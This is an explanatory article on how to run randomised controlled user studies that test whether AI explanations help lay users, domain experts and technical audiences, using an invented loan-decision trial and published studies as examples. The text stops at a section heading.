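# Randomised controlled user studies of whether an AI explanation helps its audience

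## What the trial tests and what it takes from medicine

In a randomised controlled user study of an AI explanation, researchers randomly divide people into groups, show one group an explanation of what an AI system did, show another group something else, and compare how the groups perform on the same test or task. The method comes from medicine, where researchers use it to find out whether a drug works. Researchers borrowed it because an accurate explanation can still teach its readers nothing or give them a wrong idea. Engineers who build an AI system find this hard to notice because they already know how the system works.

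### What counts as an explanation

An explanation here is information a person receives about why or how an AI system produced an output. It can take many forms, and a loan decision can illustrate three. Suppose a lender's model scores each applicant from 0 to 100. The average score is 60, and the lender approves anyone who scores 55 or more. One applicant scores 48, so the lender turns her down.

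A feature-importance explanation divides the difference between her score and the average among the facts that went into her score, which machine-learning researchers call features. A bar chart might show −14 for use of available credit, −6 for a missed payment, +5 for income and +3 for years in her current job, which together put her score 12 below the average. Lenders commonly produce such numbers with SHAP and LIME, two general-purpose methods that *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) describes as good at identifying the important features but hard to interpret and act on.

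A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the facts that would have changed the output: "If you had been using 40% of your credit limit instead of 85%, you would have scored 57 and received the loan." A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary prose: "We turned you down mainly because you are using most of your available credit and you missed a payment last spring. Your income helped, but not enough."

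All three can be true of the same decision, but they carry different information. The bar chart shows the weight of each fact but doesn't show what the applicant should do next, and people tend to infer that themselves. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored requests for a higher credit-card limit. All nine could identify which features mattered most, but four also took a feature's minus sign as a hint about which way to change it. One reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and ought to go up. A minus sign doesn't imply this. In the loan example, credit use contributed −14, but the applicant should not use even more credit.

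Seven of the nine participants made a different mistake with counterfactuals. They assumed that the features in the smallest change that would alter the decision were the ones that had mattered most to the original decision. Xuan and colleagues then ran a larger online study with 316 people. Those who saw a feature-importance chart with only a brief note on how to read it gave correct answers to 67.6% of the questions whose answers were in the chart.

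That chart may satisfy an engineer looking for a fault in the model. Whether an explanation succeeds depends on its audience, the people it is for, whom researchers define by role, knowledge and task. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort audiences by two kinds of knowledge. Developers know a lot about the technology but little about lending or medicine, bankers and doctors know their own field but little about the technology, and customers and patients know little about either. They then match the explanation methods SHAP and LIME to developers and auditors, and counterfactuals to bankers, auditors and customers. This matching is a design proposal drawn from earlier literature, and a trial could overturn it.

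There are still good reasons to expect something like it. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, point out that a bank customer can act on an explanation about her number of active loans by paying one off, but can't act on one about her age. For an automated medical diagnosis, they recommend explaining with observable symptoms rather than the underlying biology, unless the reader asks for more. Audiences also use the same material differently. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), non-specialists relied on explanations alone to understand the model's output and mostly found them insufficient, whereas experts compared them with what they already knew.

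Courts have begun to draw the same distinction. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit too low. The resulting ruling, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), requires a description that lets the customer understand which personal data went into the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough and, according to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, neither is a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. That is a sensible guess about what customers can follow, but the interviews by Xuan and colleagues give some reason to check it.

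### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers judged explanations by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which are the usual way to classify tests of explanations.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the most demanding level of evaluation application-grounded, meaning that real users do the real task. For example, loan officers decide on applications with the explanation available, and the researcher checks whether they catch more of the model's mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that an important baseline is how well explanations produced by people help others with the same task. These studies are slow and expensive because they need professionals' time.

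Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people doing a simplified task. Lay participants, who have neither professional knowledge of the subject nor technical training in AI, can replace experts, which makes a large study affordable. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given case (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to change (counterfactual simulation).

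Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains or how deep a decision tree is, instead of experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once such experiments have validated the type of model in question. Otherwise the researcher may be optimising a number unrelated to anyone's understanding.

A single project can cover more than one level. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports an application-grounded study and a human-grounded one. In the first, people with extensive knowledge of skin disease made diagnoses using a model as a second opinion. In the second, non-professionals played Blackjack with an AI assistant.

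Loan applicants fit this scheme a little awkwardly. Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate the application-grounded level with domain experts, who have professional knowledge of the task's subject, and treat lay people mainly as cheaper substitutes. An applicant reading about her own refusal is a lay person, but she is also the real user doing the real task, so her study is application-grounded. If she were reading about a stranger's refusal in an online survey, the study would be human-grounded.

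Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule for choosing a level is that the claim should match the evaluation. A researcher who claims that an explanation helps loan officers needs evidence from loan officers, or at least from people doing something close to their job. Most research on explainable AI includes no evidence from people at all. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) repeated an older complaint that AI researchers build explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%, tested a method on people.

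Suh and colleagues searched for particular words in titles and abstracts, so they surely missed some studies. They point out that even if they missed nine in ten, the share would only rise to 7%. Of the 128 studies they found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many recruited college students to judge explanations meant for pilots, doctors or security specialists.

### The call for an agreed protocol

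Sokol and Flach argued in 2020 that researchers lacked an agreed way of running user studies, in addition to the problem with the number of studies, so nobody could compare one explanation method with another. They wanted a protocol and gave medicine's randomised controlled trial as an example, but conceded that standardised user studies are "not a silver bullet".

A well-designed user study, they wrote, could answer three questions about an explanation: how effective it is for a particular audience, how much background knowledge people need to benefit from it, and how much technical skill they need to use it. Technical skill here means the ability to read the form the explanation takes, such as a chart, a probability or a feature weight. In the loan example, an officer who knows why heavy credit use worries lenders may still misread a bar that points left, while an applicant who reads the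 bar correctly may not know what "use of available credit" refers to. A researcher who finds that an explanation failed will want to know which of these happened, because the first problem calls for redrawing the chart and the second for defining the term.

Sokol and Flach hoped that a shared protocol would help counter several known distortions. One is that participants recruited through an online work platform are all computer-literate. Another is that people tend to believe they understand a mechanism better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Randomisation alone corrects neither. If everyone in a study is at ease with computers, both randomly assigned groups will be too. The protocol also has to cover recruitment and measurement, which is why medicine has standards for planning a trial (SPIRIT) and for reporting one (CONSORT).

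The illusion matters when interpreting recent results. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding text by a language model to explanatory charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding and of their trust in the AI. This supports the claim that people like written rationales and feel informed by them. A lender considering such rationales would need a separate test of whether people can say anything more accurate about the model after reading them.

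By 2024 user studies had become the accepted standard in the field, but their results were disappointing. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) describe contradictory findings within and between studies, with explanations that help, do nothing or make performance worse. They blame improvised study designs and neglect of context, and they doubt that explainable AI will ever have a single formula for evaluation. This is perhaps partly a retreat from the 2020 proposal, but medical trials have never used one measure for every disease either. Trials of a painkiller and a vaccine measure different things but share a way of making a fair comparison.

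These studies test an explanation the way a medical trial tests a drug, to find out what it does. Some critics of explainable AI in medicine have instead treated trials and explanations as alternatives, holding that trials are the better way to evaluate an AI tool. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) calls this a false dichotomy, since a hospital can have both.

### Random assignment and the effect it estimates

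Random assignment means that chance, usually a computer's random number generator, determines which group, or arm, each participant joins. In the simplest trial, one arm receives the explanation and the other receives the comparator, which is whatever participants get instead of the explanation.

Suppose 200 applicants take part, and 60 of them read charts easily. If a coin toss assigns each person to an arm, about 30 of the 60 will land in each. The coin toss also tends to balance age, patience, experience with debt and every other trait, including those no researcher thought to ask about. The arms differ at the start only by luck, so a large difference at the end is hard to attribute to anything but the explanation. Luck can still make the arms uneven, particularly in small studies, so researchers use statistical analysis to estimate how big a gap luck alone might cause.

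Random assignment differs from random sampling, which is a way of choosing who enters the study. A trial can assign 200 computer-science students to its arms perfectly at random and still show very little about loan applicants.

To say exactly what the trial estimates, imagine two scores for every participant on the same ten-question test. Y(explanation) is the score she would get after seeing the explanation, and Y(comparator) is the score she would get after seeing the comparator. The explanation's effect on her is the difference between them. Nobody can observe that difference, since she sees one or the other and only one of the two scores ever comes into existence. What a trial can estimate is the average difference in an audience, here labelled g:

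effect in audience g = average of [Y(explanation) − Y(comparator)] over the people in g

Because each arm is a random selection from the whole group, the average score in the explanation arm estimates what the whole group would have averaged with the explanation, and the average score in the comparator arm estimates what it would have averaged with the comparator. The difference between the two averages estimates the explanation's average effect relative to the comparator.

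The phrase "in audience g" matters because the same explanation can help one audience and hinder another. If the bar chart raises applicants' scores by two points and lowers loan officers' scores by one, a study with equal numbers of both will find an average gain of half a point, which describes neither group. Statisticians call such a difference in effect between groups an interaction. The trial can show that the chart works differently for officers and applicants, but because people are not randomly assigned to be one or the other, professional knowledge is only one possible reason. The two groups may also differ in age, schooling or familiarity with charts.

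Random assignment helps keep existing differences between people from being mistaken for an effect of the explanation. Suppose the lender instead put a "Why?" button on its decision page and later tested both the people who clicked it and the people who did not. These groups would differ in more than whether they had read the explanation. For example, half the audience might be comfortable with numbers and score 8 out of 10 with or without a useless explanation, while the other half score 5. If 80% of the comfortable half and 20% of the others click the button, the readers will average 7.4 and the non-readers 5.6, so the useless explanation will appear to raise scores by 1.8 points. With random assignment, both groups would average about 6.5.

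In general, the gap between readers and non-readers is the sum of two things:

gap = (average effect on those who read) + (average Y(comparator) among readers − average Y(comparator) among non-readers)

The second bracket, called selection bias, is the difference that would exist even if nobody had seen the explanation. It can also be negative. If the people who click are mostly confused, a helpful explanation may look harmful. Adjusting for measured differences helps somewhat, but unmeasured ones remain.

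The choice to read an explanation can also depend on motives that no skills test would measure. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans with an AI's predictions of default risk. According to the registry entry, Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), chance determined whether a participant's pay depended on repayment. Participants whose pay did depend on it sought out the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. The avoidance faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial. Officers at a real bank who choose to read explanations may therefore differ from their colleagues in what they would rather not know, and comparing the two groups would mix that difference with any effect of the explanation.

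### The loan trial

Medical researchers commonly describe a trial by four parts: population, intervention, comparator and outcome. The same four parts describe an invented trial for the lender in this section's example, who now wants to know whether the feature-importance chart helps anyone. The trial has two audiences.

| Part | A blood-pressure drug | The loan trial |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with high blood pressure | Loan applicants (lay participants) and loan officers (domain experts) |
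| Intervention | The new tablet | The model's score and the lender's decision, with the feature-importance chart |
| Comparator | The standard tablet or a dummy | The same score and decision, without the chart |
| Outcome | Blood pressure after twelve weeks | Score on a ten-question test about the model's behaviour |

Both audiences look at the same past applications. The study randomly assigns applicants and officers to the two arms separately, so the lender gets an estimate for each audience. The test score is the primary outcome, the single measure chosen in advance as the basis for the main conclusion. Officers also decide which applications to approve, because understanding the model better is of limited use to the lender if the officers' decisions stay the same. Reviewing these applications is close to the officers' actual work. The applicants are reading other people's files, so for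 them the study is human-grounded.

An explanation is a less simple intervention than a pill because it combines content with a way of presenting it. If applicants do badly with a bar chart of feature contributions, the fault could lie with either. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) dealt with this by showing its feature-importance scores and counterfactuals as sentences, tables and visual displays. The comparator also needs care. The lender's trial compares the chart with no chart, so it cannot show whether any extra material would have done as well, even a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no useful information.

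In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people online accepted or rejected eight loan requests with no AI, with an AI alone, or with an AI and one of four types of explanation. Feature-based explanations did not improve accuracy over the other conditions. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, even though participants found them less understandable. A lender that had asked people only which explanation was clearest might therefore have rejected the more useful one.

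Results with professionals look somewhat different. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information-systems researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment that varied whether loan evaluators could see the main signals behind an algorithm's recommendation. Seeing them did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but their disagreements became more selective and more often corrected a mistake. The two studies also used different algorithms, explanations and loans, so any of these, rather than the audience, could explain the contrast. The loan trial holds them constant and gives both audiences the same chart.

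## Choosing lay, domain-expert or technical participants

The lender has to decide who counts as an applicant and who counts as a loan officer before it shows its chart to both audiences. A student applying for her first credit card and a retired bank manager applying for a car loan are both applicants, but the manager already knows how lenders make decisions. Medical researchers decide who can enter a trial using eligibility criteria, the conditions a person must meet to take part.

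### Turning an audience into eligibility criteria

The lender can take most of its criteria from the role, knowledge and task that define each audience. It helps to list domain knowledge and technical skill separately, and to add the person's stake in the decision. For the loan trial, the criteria might look like this:

| Criterion | Loan applicants | Loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Applied for consumer credit in the past two years | Decides on consumer loans every week |
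| Domain knowledge | Has never worked in lending | Has worked in lending for at least two years |
| Technical skill | Any level | Any level |
| Stake | Expects to apply for credit again | Answers to an employer for loans that go bad |

The lender deliberately doesn't require participants to have technical skill. If it admitted only applicants who can read a bar chart, the chart would help more in the trial than in real use, where some applicants can't read one. A short test of prior knowledge before assignment lets the researcher include them and still see whether the chart helps only skilled readers. Requiring the skill makes sense when everyone in the real audience has it, as with engineers who use feature weights to look for faults in a model.

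A personal stake in the decision is the hardest criterion to reproduce. Participants reading about a stranger's loan refusal lose nothing if they misunderstand it. Stake can even affect whether people look at an explanation, as it did in Chan's experiment with people acting as loan officers. Paying participants for correct answers gives them a reason to concentrate, but it is a weak substitute for wanting the loan.

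Strict criteria can also exclude some of the people an explanation is meant for. The lender's list excludes former bank tellers who want a mortgage. That makes the two groups easier to tell apart, but the trial won't show whether the explanation helps these customers.

### Domain expertise and AI expertise

Papers on explanations often compare "experts" with "novices" without much agreement on what the experts are expert in. A person can know a lot about lending, a lot about AI, both or neither:

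| | No technical training in AI | Technical training in AI |
|---|---|---|
| **No professional knowledge of lending** | A loan applicant | A machine-learning engineer who has just joined the lender |
| **Professional knowledge of lending** | A loan officer | A credit-risk analyst who builds scoring models |

A loan officer may notice that the model has treated a seasonal worker's winter income as typical. A machine-learning engineer is more likely to know that a feature's contribution describes the model's behaviour, and that changing that feature in real life may not make someone a safer borrower. A participant can have either kind of knowledge without the other. Skill in reading charts and probabilities is a third kind, which a weather forecaster may have without knowing anything about lending or machine learning.

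AI expertise doesn't guarantee that someone will read an explanation correctly. Sokol and Vogt cite studies in which both AI experts and lay people misinterpreted explanations or came to trust a system too much. Expertise also doesn't seem to stop people from wanting explanations. A survey about 14 software systems in *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) found that people with more affinity for technology, particularly those with a computer-science background, wanted fewer explanations than others for conventional programs, but about as many for programs that used AI.

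### When lay participants can stand in for experts

Whether lay participants can replace experts in a particular study depends on whether a correct answer needs knowledge that only the expert has.

Suppose the lender wants to know whether people can tell from its chart which fact lowered a score the most. The answer is in the chart, so lay participants are well suited to this test. It could catch a fault that Sokol and Vogt describe, where diagrams of decision trees have misled people into choosing the top feature as the most important. If several hundred lay participants make that mistake, the designer has good reason to redraw the diagram before taking up a professional's time. If they read it correctly, the designer still has to try it on professionals, who may bring their own expectations to it.

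To test whether an explanation helps people catch an AI's errors, a study needs participants who can recognise those errors. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an explanation helps a dermatologist notice that an AI has mistaken a harmless growth for a melanoma. The explanation highlights part of the photograph. A dermatologist can look there and see that the signs of melanoma are missing, but a lay participant can see only that the AI has highlighted something. If the highlighting makes lay participants agree with the AI more often, the researcher has learned that it is persuasive, which could help or harm patients.

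A researcher can partly avoid this problem by giving lay participants a task they know something about, such as a card game. The results then apply to people with modest skill at cards, and applying them to experts such as dermatologists requires further argument.

### Concept explanations for clinicians and blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, published in December 2025, describes one study of each kind. Both used concept models, which first predict attributes that people have names for and then use them to predict an answer. The skin model predicted 22 clinical signs, such as plaque and scale, and then whether a growth was malignant. The blackjack model predicted attributes such as the player's card total and the dealer's first card, and then recommended a move.

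These intermediate predictions were the explanation. Some participants could also move sliders to change the predictions and watch the model's answer update. Some saw saliency maps as well, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction.

| | Dermatology study | Blackjack study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology | 104 people, mostly university staff and students, none of them professional players |
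| Task | Tell melanoma from a benign growth in 10 images | Choose moves in 15 games, the first without the model |
| Model's accuracy | 70% on the images shown | About 99% or 81%, depending on the arm |
| Arms | Two: concepts with sliders; concepts with sliders and saliency maps | Eight: each of two models with no explanation, concepts, concepts with sliders, or concepts with sliders and saliency maps |

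Among the blackjack players, concept explanations alone raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the inaccurate one. The p-value was 0.042. Players who used the sliders did not do significantly better than those who didn't.

The clinicians diagnosed 75.0% of cases correctly with concepts and sliders, and 81.7% when they also had saliency maps, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). Every clinician had concept explanations, so the study could not test whether these helped them. It therefore could not check whether the clearest result from the lay study also holds for experts.

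Both studies tested adding saliency maps, but even these results don't allow a reliable comparison of audiences. With the inaccurate blackjack model, players who had the maps did better than players who had only concepts and sliders: 83.5% against 75.7% among those who left the sliders alone, and 86.6% against 84.3% among those who used them. With the accurate model, players who had the maps did slightly worse. These subgroups are small, but they suggest that the value of a saliency map may depend on how good the model is. The clinicians' model was worse than either blackjack model on the cases it was given, so a difference between clinicians and players might come entirely from the models.

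Here the audience is confounded with the task, the model and the choice of arms, meaning that they differ together and the data cannot separate their effects. The researchers suggest that clinicians used the AI as a second opinion because they had the knowledge to judge for themselves, while lay players may have followed it when unsure. This is plausible, but they offer it only as a hypothesis.

As part of their evidence, the researchers report that clinicians agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 65.6% of the images where they moved a slider and on 81.8% of the others. They interpret this difference as better-judged trust. But the clinicians chose when to move a slider, and probably did so most often when they already doubted the model. The lender's "Why?" button had the same problem.

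The researchers also say they ran the larger lay study to address the small number of clinicians. Adding blackjack players gives no information about dermatologists, although it does make the estimate for blackjack players more precise. To find out whether expertise changes the effect, a researcher would have to show the same images, model and explanations to both dermatologists and another group.

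### Different audiences on the same task

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine for *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. The physicians in the second group often look at chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. Both groups are domain experts in the broad sense, so the study compares specialists with other doctors.

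All the physicians reviewed the same eight cases, each with a short clinical history, written findings and a proposed diagnosis. Four of the cases, chosen at random for each physician, also had an explanation in the form of arrows on the X-ray pointing to the area behind the diagnosis. A senior radiologist on the research team prepared all the advice, but about half the physicians read that it came from an AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

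Gaube and colleagues analysed six of the cases. The arrows raised the accuracy of the non-radiologists by 5.66 percentage points (p = 0.042) and that of the radiologists by 3.41 points (p = 0.120). These results do not show that explanations help non-specialists more, even though only the non-radiologists' gain was statistically significant. The gains differ by 2.25 points, and Gaube and colleagues report no test of that difference. The two p-values imply that the difference has a standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate, of about 3.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from radiologists gaining about five points more to the other physicians gaining about nine points more.

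The cases may also have been too easy for the radiologists to show much benefit. Those given advice with arrows, labelled as coming from an AI, were right almost 95% of the time. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably too. Before running such a trial, a researcher should check that the cases leave both groups room to improve, or an effect of case difficulty may look like an effect of expertise.

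Gaube and colleagues also measured accuracy in an unusual way. Because the advice was always correct, physicians counted as accurate whenever they agreed with it, and one who agreed with everything would have had a perfect score. The researchers chose correct advice to test an ideal case, and they acknowledge this limitation. In their earlier study with the same materials, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice. The arrows may have helped people see what was on the X-ray, or simply made them more willing to agree.

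A more recent study, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, suggests that specialists can gain about as much as less specialised doctors. Ten lung-cancer oncologists and ten less specialised doctors predicted whether patients' disease would come under control, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and a SHAP explanation. The specialists' sensitivity, the share of positive cases they identified, rose from 0.68 to 0.83, and the others' rose from 0.77 to 0.90. Because the doctors saw the prediction and explanation together, the gain could be due to either, or to a second look at the case.

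Those studies vary domain expertise, whereas *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) varied AI expertise. Its participants were 96 undergraduates from an AI course and 83 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. To enter the AI group, students had to score at least 4 out of 5 on a knowledge test and report at least some knowledge of AI. The workers had to report that they had no knowledge of AI or programming and had taken no AI classes. These criteria produced two very different groups and excluded everyone in between.

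AI students and a second group of participants watched three robots make identical moves across a field of boulders and a river of lava. One robot gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language, one only announced them, and one displayed unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each available move was. Both groups generally liked the robot that gave reasons, but the AI students had about twice the odds of the other group of ranking the robot with the numbers higher. The AI students found this robot harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but judged it more intelligent.

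Many of the students believed they could use the numbers to diagnose faults, although the numbers contained no information about why one move was better than another. Some people without AI training were instead impressed because they couldn't understand the numbers. One wrote of the robot that gave them, "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

This is a useful warning to developers who test explanations on their colleagues. However, it concerns people's impressions, since participants ranked the robots but were not tested on what they understood. AI training is also confounded with recruitment source. The groups were similar in age and education, but students from one university and paid online workers may differ in other ways.

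Later work doesn't suggest that AI expertise makes people uncritical in general. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, gave three kinds of labelled explanation to ten machine-learning novices and ten experts. The experts complained about missing detail. The novices tended to rate the explanations more favourably, but with 20 people the difference was inconclusive (p = 0.082). Everyone received explanations, so the study can't show whether they helped either group.

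Including an arm without the explanation lets a study test whether the explanation helps each group. In *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), a doctoral thesis, practitioners from a retailer and university researchers took part in the same treatment-control comparison. In both groups, people who received the explanation agreed more than those who didn't that they understood why a model made large errors. The thesis reports a stronger result among the researchers because their chi-square statistic, which measures how far the answers depart from chance, was larger. That statistic also grows with the number of people in a group, so the larger value doesn't establish that the researchers benefited more.

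### Finding the participants

Experts are hard to recruit. Gaube and colleagues wanted 128 physicians in each group and fell short in both, although they approached hospitals across the United States and Canada and asked for only 10 to 15 minutes. The short session also limited the number of cases they could include. A researcher who expects to find only a dozen specialists should probably use just two arms, including the one needed to answer the main question. In the dermatology study, that would have been an arm without concept explanations.

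Students are the usual substitute for an explanation's intended audience. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used 28 student volunteers who were generally interested in AI research. Of these, 18 rated their familiarity with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at the top of a five-point scale. Such students are a poor choice for a study of bank customers but a reasonable one for a study of how future developers read explanations, which is how Ehsan and colleagues defend their own use of AI students.

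Online panels reach people outside universities, but nearly all panel members are comfortable with computers, which is the bias Sokol and Flach warned about. In the robot study, every participant used a smartphone and a laptop daily, and none was older than 25. The lender could also write to some of the customers who apply by telephone or at a branch, and show them the chart on paper. This would cost more per person but would include the applicants most likely to struggle with the chart.

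### Participants who answer with AI

Another problem with online recruitment is that a participant may now be a computer program. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that completes surveys by itself. It takes on an invented age, education and income, pauses as if reading, moves the mouse and makes typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks.

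Two of its other abilities matter more for a trial of explanations. It can read a short text and answer comprehension questions about it, which is roughly what participants do in the lender's trial. It also adjusts its apparent knowledge to fit its invented identity. Asked for the capitals of US states, it got 95.5% right when posing as a person with a postgraduate degree and 30.0% right as a person who had not finished high school. It might therefore pass as a lay participant on a prior-knowledge test.

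Randomisation spreads such programs evenly between the arms, on average, but it doesn't make them harmless. If a share p of the participants are programs, the trial estimates a mixture:

measured effect = (1 − p) × effect on people + p × effect on programs

Suppose the chart raises people's scores by 1 point out of 10, and 16% of participants are programs. The measured effect falls to 0.84 if the programs answer at random and gain nothing, and rises to 1.64 if they read the chart well and gain 5 points. The comparison between audiences is especially vulnerable. If the lender recruits its officers through their employers and its applicants through an online panel, programs will distort only the applicants' result, so the chart may appear to work differently for the two audiences when it doesn't.

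Researchers disagree about how common this is. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing the checks in a single survey is much easier than remaining on a panel that verifies devices and tracks each member's behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies online participants, and another used to advise it.

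Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers as probably not human. The study flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk, where Ehsan and colleagues had recruited their lay group years earlier. The flagged answers were poor, while chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. This suggests that the flagged answers came from older, scripted bots.

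Prolific's detector caught all 125 chatbot-completed surveys in a test and wrongly flagged none of 124 human ones. Westwood replied that nobody outside the company can check the detector. A program able to evade it would also have counted as a person. The low figure is good evidence that crude automation is rare on most panels in the study, but weaker evidence about programs built to avoid detection.

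People who ask a chatbot for help are a separate and probably more common problem. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. If the lender asks applicants to describe in their own words how the model works, some of the descriptions may reflect a chatbot's output rather than the applicants' understanding.

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* ranks text-heavy tasks as the most exposed to contamination, and studies that supervise participants or check their identity as less exposed. It also notes that no independent researchers have tested the platforms' countermeasures against a determined opponent. The lender could hold some sessions in person or over video and check whether the chart has a similar effect there. It could also try several plausible values of p in the formula above and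 check whether its conclusion still holds.

The article also raises the harder question of when help from AI is simply part of how people now respond. An applicant who receives a confusing refusal may well paste it into a chatbot at home. The lender should allow chatbots in both arms if it wants to know how well informed such applicants end up, but it has to keep them out if it wants to know whether the chart is clear by itself.

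### Replacing participants with language models

Some researchers now propose using language models as participants, because recruiting a dozen dermatologists can take months. A developer with 20 versions of a chart can't test them all on loan officers, but could test them on a model simulating one and keep the best few.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) makes the most developed case for this use. Earlier work had reproduced the conclusions of a single user study, whereas this paper compares 14 models with human results from five studies to test whether the models rank competing explanations as people do. It argues that a model can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong. Suppose people would average 7 with chart A and 6 with chart B, and the model scores 9.0 and 8.2. Its errors, +2.0 and +2.2, differ by only 0.2, which is less than the 1-point gap between the charts, so A still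 comes first. The model can get the order wrong only when its errors differ by at least as much as people's scores do, which is more likely when those scores are close.

To compare audiences, the model must also play a loan officer and an applicant with the right differences between them. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes an experiment that gave several models identical descriptions of economists and lay people. Economists should be less easily swayed by how a question is worded, but only one of the models reproduced that difference. If a lender simulated its officers this way, the results might reflect its choice of model more than the officers themselves.

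Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared 30 people with simulations by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and found signs of bias and a lack of depth in the model's judgements. They present their work as a case study of the difficulties, without a verdict for or against simulation, and newer models may do better. Sokol and Vogt (2024) doubted more generally that simulated participants would give meaningful results, because each setting in which people use explanations is so specific.

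*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, reviews evidence for and against replacing human participants with AI simulations. Simulated answers sometimes match the human average, and they improve when the model works from a long interview with a real person instead of a few demographic facts. They also tend to vary less than real answers and to miss differences within groups. The reviewers suspect simulations are least accurate for the people who are most expensive to reach. If so, they will be least accurate for specialists, the participants researchers would most like to replace.

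According to the same review, simulated respondents are useful for testing a questionnaire before people see it, which would suit the loan trial well. The lender could give a language model its ten questions with the score and decision but without the chart. If the model answered most of them correctly, the questions would probably be revealing their own answers, and the lender could rewrite them before taking up its officers' time.

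## What the explanation is compared with

Once the lender has its applicants and officers, it has to decide what to show the people who don't get the chart. A trial measures only the difference between its arms, so a chart that looks impressive beside one comparator can look useless beside another. The lender has five main options:

| Comparator | What participants see instead of the chart | Question the trial answers |
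|---|---|---|
| No AI | The application and nothing else | Do the score and chart together help? |
| The AI's output alone | The application, score and decision | Does the chart add anything to the score? |
| Placebic explanation | The score and decision, with "The model calculated this score from the applicant's details" | Does the chart's information matter, or would anything that looks like an explanation do? |
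| Deliberately wrong explanation | The score and decision, with a chart whose bars are swapped | Do people use what the chart says, and does a false one harm them? |
| Best simple alternative | The score and decision, with a list of past applications sorted by score | Is the chart better than something cheaper? |

### No AI, or the AI's output alone

Suppose the lender gives its officers old applications for loans whose outcomes it knows, and counts how often they make the right decision. Officers working without AI are right 62% of the time. Officers who see only the model's score are right 71% of the time, those who see the score with a placebic explanation 72%, and those who see the score with the chart 74%.

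If the lender compares the chart arm only with officers who have no AI, it will find a gain of 12 percentage points and may advertise the chart on the strength of it. The gain is really a sum:

(score and chart − no AI) = (score − no AI) + (score and placebic text − score) + (score and chart − score and placebic text)

12 = 9 + 1 + 2

Nine of the 12 points come from the model's advice, which the officers would have had without any explanation. One comes from having something to read that looks like a reason, and two come from the information in the chart. The comparison with no AI could also hide harm. If the chart confused officers and cut their accuracy from 71% to 69%, they would still be seven points more accurate than the officers without AI.

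The lung-cancer study of SHAP explanations does not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's advice. Gaube and colleagues avoided this problem by giving physicians advice on every X-ray and adding arrows, as the explanation, to only some.

A study that claims an explanation helps needs, at minimum, a comparison group that sees the AI's output without the explanation. An arm without AI is useful to a lender deciding whether to buy the system, but it makes little sense for a comprehension test, because people who have never seen the model's scores can only guess how it behaves.

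### The copy machine and the salad

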